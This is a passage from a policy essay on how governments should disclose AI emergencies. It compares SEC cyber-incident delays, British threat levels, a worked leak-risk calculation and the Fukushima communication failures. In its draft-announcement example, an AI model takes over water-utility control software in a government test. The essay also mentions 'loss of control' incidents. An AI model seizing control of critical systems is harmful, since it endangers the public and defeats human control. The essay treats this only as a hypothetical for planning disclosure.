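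- A report would reveal a confidential source or sensitive security or police information.
- The government is about to disrupt the attack, for example by arresting the hackers or seizing their equipment.

Fear of panic is not on the list, and neither is embarrassment.

The attorney general can also delay only part of a report, so a company might have to publish when an attack happened but not how it worked. Anyone who wants a second delay should ask at least five business days before the first one ends and estimate how long the risk will last. If the danger passes, the department can end the delay early. If the attorney general refuses a request or does not answer in time, the company has to publish by the original deadline.

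The telephone company AT&T used this procedure in 2024. On 19 April it learned that someone claimed to have copied its customers' call logs. *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident* (Friedman, 2024) reported that the company disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim, and that the theft affected "nearly all" of its customers. According to the company's filing, quoted in a letter from Senator Charles Grassley, the Justice Department found on 9 May and again on 5 June that a delay was warranted.

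By July, AT&T understood that the authorities had caught at least one suspect, so the delay may have helped the investigation. But it also left customers unaware for nearly three months that criminals might have their call records. The records did not include the content of calls, but criminals could use them to learn that someone had phoned a journalist or a domestic violence shelter.

The rule may not last. In April, the American Bankers Association and four other groups asked the SEC to rescind the requirement for a specific incident report and return to having companies disclose material incidents under more general principles (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures*, 2026). The SEC is reviewing many of its disclosure requirements, and A&O Shearman expects some final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*,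 2026). Even if the SEC rescinds this requirement, another government could copy the fixed periods and the partial delays.

The securities rule would need one change if it were copied for AI emergencies. It lets the attorney general decide whether a company may keep a secret, but in an AI emergency the government would be extending its own secrecy. Someone outside the responsible ministry, such as a legislative committee, should therefore at least receive each renewal and the reasons for it.

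### British terrorism threat levels

Britain publishes its terrorism threat level but not the secret intelligence behind it. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, based at the security service MI5, sets the level by judging how likely an attack is. Until August 2006 the government shared the level with officials, the police and some businesses, but not with the public.

The secrecy caused trouble after the London bombings of 7 July 2005, which killed 52 people. The analysts had lowered the threat level about six weeks before the attack, and the *New York Times* published part of their leaked assessment later in July. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee accepted that lowering the level had not been unreasonable, but recommended making the system more transparent. The following summer the government replaced its seven secret levels with five public ones (low, moderate, substantial,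 severe and critical) and published a short definition of each.

The new system had its first test within ten days. On 10 August 2006, police arrested people suspected of plotting to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and the analysts raised the level to critical. Passengers faced new restrictions on hand luggage and could learn from the published level why the restrictions existed.

Britain publishes the existence of a threat and the criteria for each threat level, but withholds the evidence and some of the measures, such as extra security at particular buildings. The fifth part of a determination, its legal basis, does not apply because the threat level does not give the government any emergency powers. A government could use a similar scale for AI to warn people without declaring an emergency.

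Analysts rather than ministers set Britain's terrorism threat level, which makes it harder to accuse a government of raising it for political reasons. The United States had a colour-coded scale run by the secretary of homeland security. Tom Ridge, a former secretary, wrote in 2009 that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level shortly before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether politics was the reason. The level did not change. Suspicion of this kind would be worse with AI, because officials may favour particular companies as well as political parties.

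The scale's main weakness is that it gives most people little to do. From 2006 to 2025 the main British level never fell below "substantial", which is defined as an attack being likely. A household cannot stay on guard for two decades. The United States dropped its colour-coded levels in 2011 and replaced them with alerts that describe the threat, recommend precautions and carry an expiry date.

### Weighing the risk of a leak

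Officials who prefer to wait also have to consider what happens if the secret leaks. The following losses are invented to show how the calculation works.

An AI model has found a serious flaw at a company that processes card payments. The company can repair the flaw in 21 days without help from banks or shops. If the government announces the danger today, criminals will start looking for the flaw and some people will withdraw cash, causing a total loss of 100. If it waits seven days, the company will have fixed the worst of the flaw, and the loss from an announcement will be 50. If it waits 21 days, the loss will be 20, mostly because people will be angry that they heard so late.

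If the secret leaks, the loss is greater than 100, because the flaw is still open and the government can no longer control how the public finds out. The loss is 130 under the seven-day plan and rises to 160 under the 21-day plan because officials have to defend a longer silence.

If the chance of a leak on any day is q, the secret survives n days with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At 5 per cent a day, a secret lasts 21 days with probability 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent. The expected loss from waiting that long is therefore 0.34 × 20 + 0.66 × 160, or about 112. The other results follow in the same way:

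| Plan | Loss if the secret holds | Loss if it leaks | Expected loss at 5% a day | Expected loss at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce now | 100 | Does not apply | 100 | 100 |
| Wait 7 days | 50 | 130 | **74** | 55 |
| Wait 21 days | 20 | 160 | 112 | **47** |

If the risk of a leak is 1 per cent a day, the secret has an 81 per cent chance of lasting three weeks, so the minister should wait for the full repair. At 5 per cent a day, the secret will probably leak within three weeks, and waiting that long becomes the worst of the three plans. Waiting one week is still worth the risk, because the secret has a 70 per cent chance of lasting that long. With these losses, the three-week wait is best if the daily risk is below about 1.5 per cent, and an immediate announcement is best if it is above about 13 per cent.

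The daily risk of a leak depends largely on how many people know. If each of them independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking on any day, the daily risk is about 1 per cent for a group of ten and about 5 per cent for a group of 50. Briefing another 40 people would therefore change the best plan from 21 days to seven. The June order to Anthropic, which became public the same evening, is a more extreme case.

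Preparing for a leak also lowers the expected loss. If a ready statement reduced the loss from any leak by 30, then with a 5 per cent daily chance of a leak, the expected loss would fall from 74 to 65 for the seven-day plan and from 112 to 93 for the 21-day plan. An hour spent on the statement in step 5 may therefore be more useful than another hour of arguing about dates.

The sum leaves out a good deal:

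- The risk is unlikely to be the same every day. It jumps when officials brief a new group or when engineers start visible work.
- A leak on day 2 does not cost the same as a leak on day 20, when the repair is nearly complete.
- An average hides the worst case. Even at 1 per cent a day, the 21-day plan has a 19 per cent chance of the largest loss in the table. A cautious minister might accept a slightly higher average loss and wait only a week.
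- Criminals may find the flaw themselves without any leak.
- The losses fall on different people. Officials avoid an awkward week by waiting, while a shopkeeper who might have arranged another way to take payments loses the chance.
- Voters may have a right to know that does not depend on whether secrecy lowers the total loss.

The officials who supply the numbers may also prefer one of the answers, and they can produce almost any result by adjusting how much harm they expect from a leak. They should therefore write down their estimates before calculating the result and let someone outside the team challenge them.

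### What an announcement must contain

When the government does publish, the announcement should cover five things. These drafts continue the water example:

| Content | Draft |
|---|---|
| What is known | "In a government test, an AI model took over the control software that most water utilities use. We have no evidence of a real attack." |
| What is uncertain | "We do not know whether anyone else has found the same flaw." |
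| What people should do | "Tap water is safe to drink. Keep enough drinking water at home for one day. You do not need to leave home or buy more than that." |
| Which powers the government is using | "Under the emergency law, we have ordered utilities to take control systems offline until they install the repair. The order ends in seven days unless Parliament approves it." |
| When the next update comes | "We will report again at 9 am tomorrow, even if nothing has changed." |

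Officials may want to leave out uncertainty for fear of looking weak. In five experiments with more than 5,000 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. Giving a range of numbers reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly. Vague verbal warnings that a figure might be wrong reduced trust more. The experiments concerned subjects such as unemployment and migration, so the results may not predict how frightened people respond, but they give officials a reason to state uncertainty precisely.

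The advice should tell people both what they need to do and what they don't. A family told to store water, but not how much, may buy as much as it can carry. Citing the legal powers behind an order lets utilities know that it is binding, and lets lawyers and legislators check that those powers allow it.

A fixed time for the next update gives people a reason to wait before they act on a rumour. It also puts pressure on officials, who must find something out by then or admit that they have not. If they miss the deadline, people may reasonably conclude that things have got worse.

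### Fukushima

Japan's government announced the Fukushima nuclear emergency promptly but failed to inform people about the evidence. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared a nuclear emergency that evening, and the government ordered people living near the plant to leave. Within hours, the government had therefore made public the emergency, its legal basis and the main measures.

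The next day Koichiro Nakamura, a spokesman for the nuclear safety agency, told reporters that a reactor core might be melting. He was right, but the agency soon replaced him, and in later briefings officials preferred to speak of damaged fuel. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also avoided the word "meltdown". During a press conference on 14 March, a colleague passed a TEPCO vice-president a note with an instruction from the company's president, Masataka Shimizu, not to use it. TEPCO did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May.

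In March 2011, officials avoided the word "meltdown", which made the situation sound less serious than the experts believed it was. The best defence of their caution is that nobody could see inside the Fukushima reactors and the word would have reminded people of Chernobyl. But they could still have said, "We think that at least one core is melting, but we cannot yet confirm it," which is roughly what Nakamura had said.

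TEPCO also had a definition of a meltdown in its emergency manual, which was damage to more than 5 per cent of the core. Its estimates for two reactors were well above that by 14 March 2011, but it said for years that it had no clear standard and only admitted in February 2016 that the manual contained one. Officials in an AI emergency may be just as reluctant to say "loss of control". The federal guidance of October 2026 already defines a control incident, but the definition will help only if the people who write the announcements know about it.

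The government published its radiation forecasts later than it could have. Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI that predicted where the wind would carry radioactive material. The instruments at the plant had lost power, so technicians did not know how much was escaping and ran the system with an assumed amount. The maps could still show which direction the material would travel. The government published the first results on 23 March and most of the others from late April, although it had given forecasts to the US military on 14 March.

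Many people from the town of Namie had fled north-west to the district of Tsushima, where wind and rain brought heavy contamination on 15 March. In May, Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said that officials had held back the forecasts because they feared panic. Namie's mayor, Tamotsu Baba, likened withholding them to murder.

A committee appointed by the government thought the forecasts could have helped towns choose better routes and times for evacuation, but a commission appointed by parliament thought they were too unreliable, without data on the release, to guide the first evacuations. Both views are compatible with publishing the forecast maps with a clear warning about the missing data. In 2021 the UN's scientific committee on radiation reported no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident. The delay therefore seems to have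 damaged trust more than health, though the officials could not have known that when they withheld the forecasts.

### Corrections and reviews

An announcement made in the first hours of an emergency will probably contain mistakes. Whoever made the announcement should then say which statement was wrong, what replaces it and whether people should now do something different. This correction should reach everyone who received the original. If the minister went on television to tell households to store water and then learned that the supply was safe, a note on a ministry website would reach very few of them.

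TEPCO took five years to correct itself. In June 2016, a panel of lawyers confirmed Shimizu's instruction, and Naomi Hirose, then the company's president, apologised for what he called a cover-up. A review scheduled at the start might have found the manual and the note while residents were still deciding whether to believe official advice about going home.

CNAS recommends a permanent mechanism for reviewing AI incidents and learning from them. The reviews could cover the disclosure decision as well as the technical response. Reviewers would compare officials' first-day predictions with what happened: how many people learned the secret, when it leaked, how many households followed the advice, and whether attackers used anything in the announcement. The next minister could then use those figures when deciding what to disclose and when.
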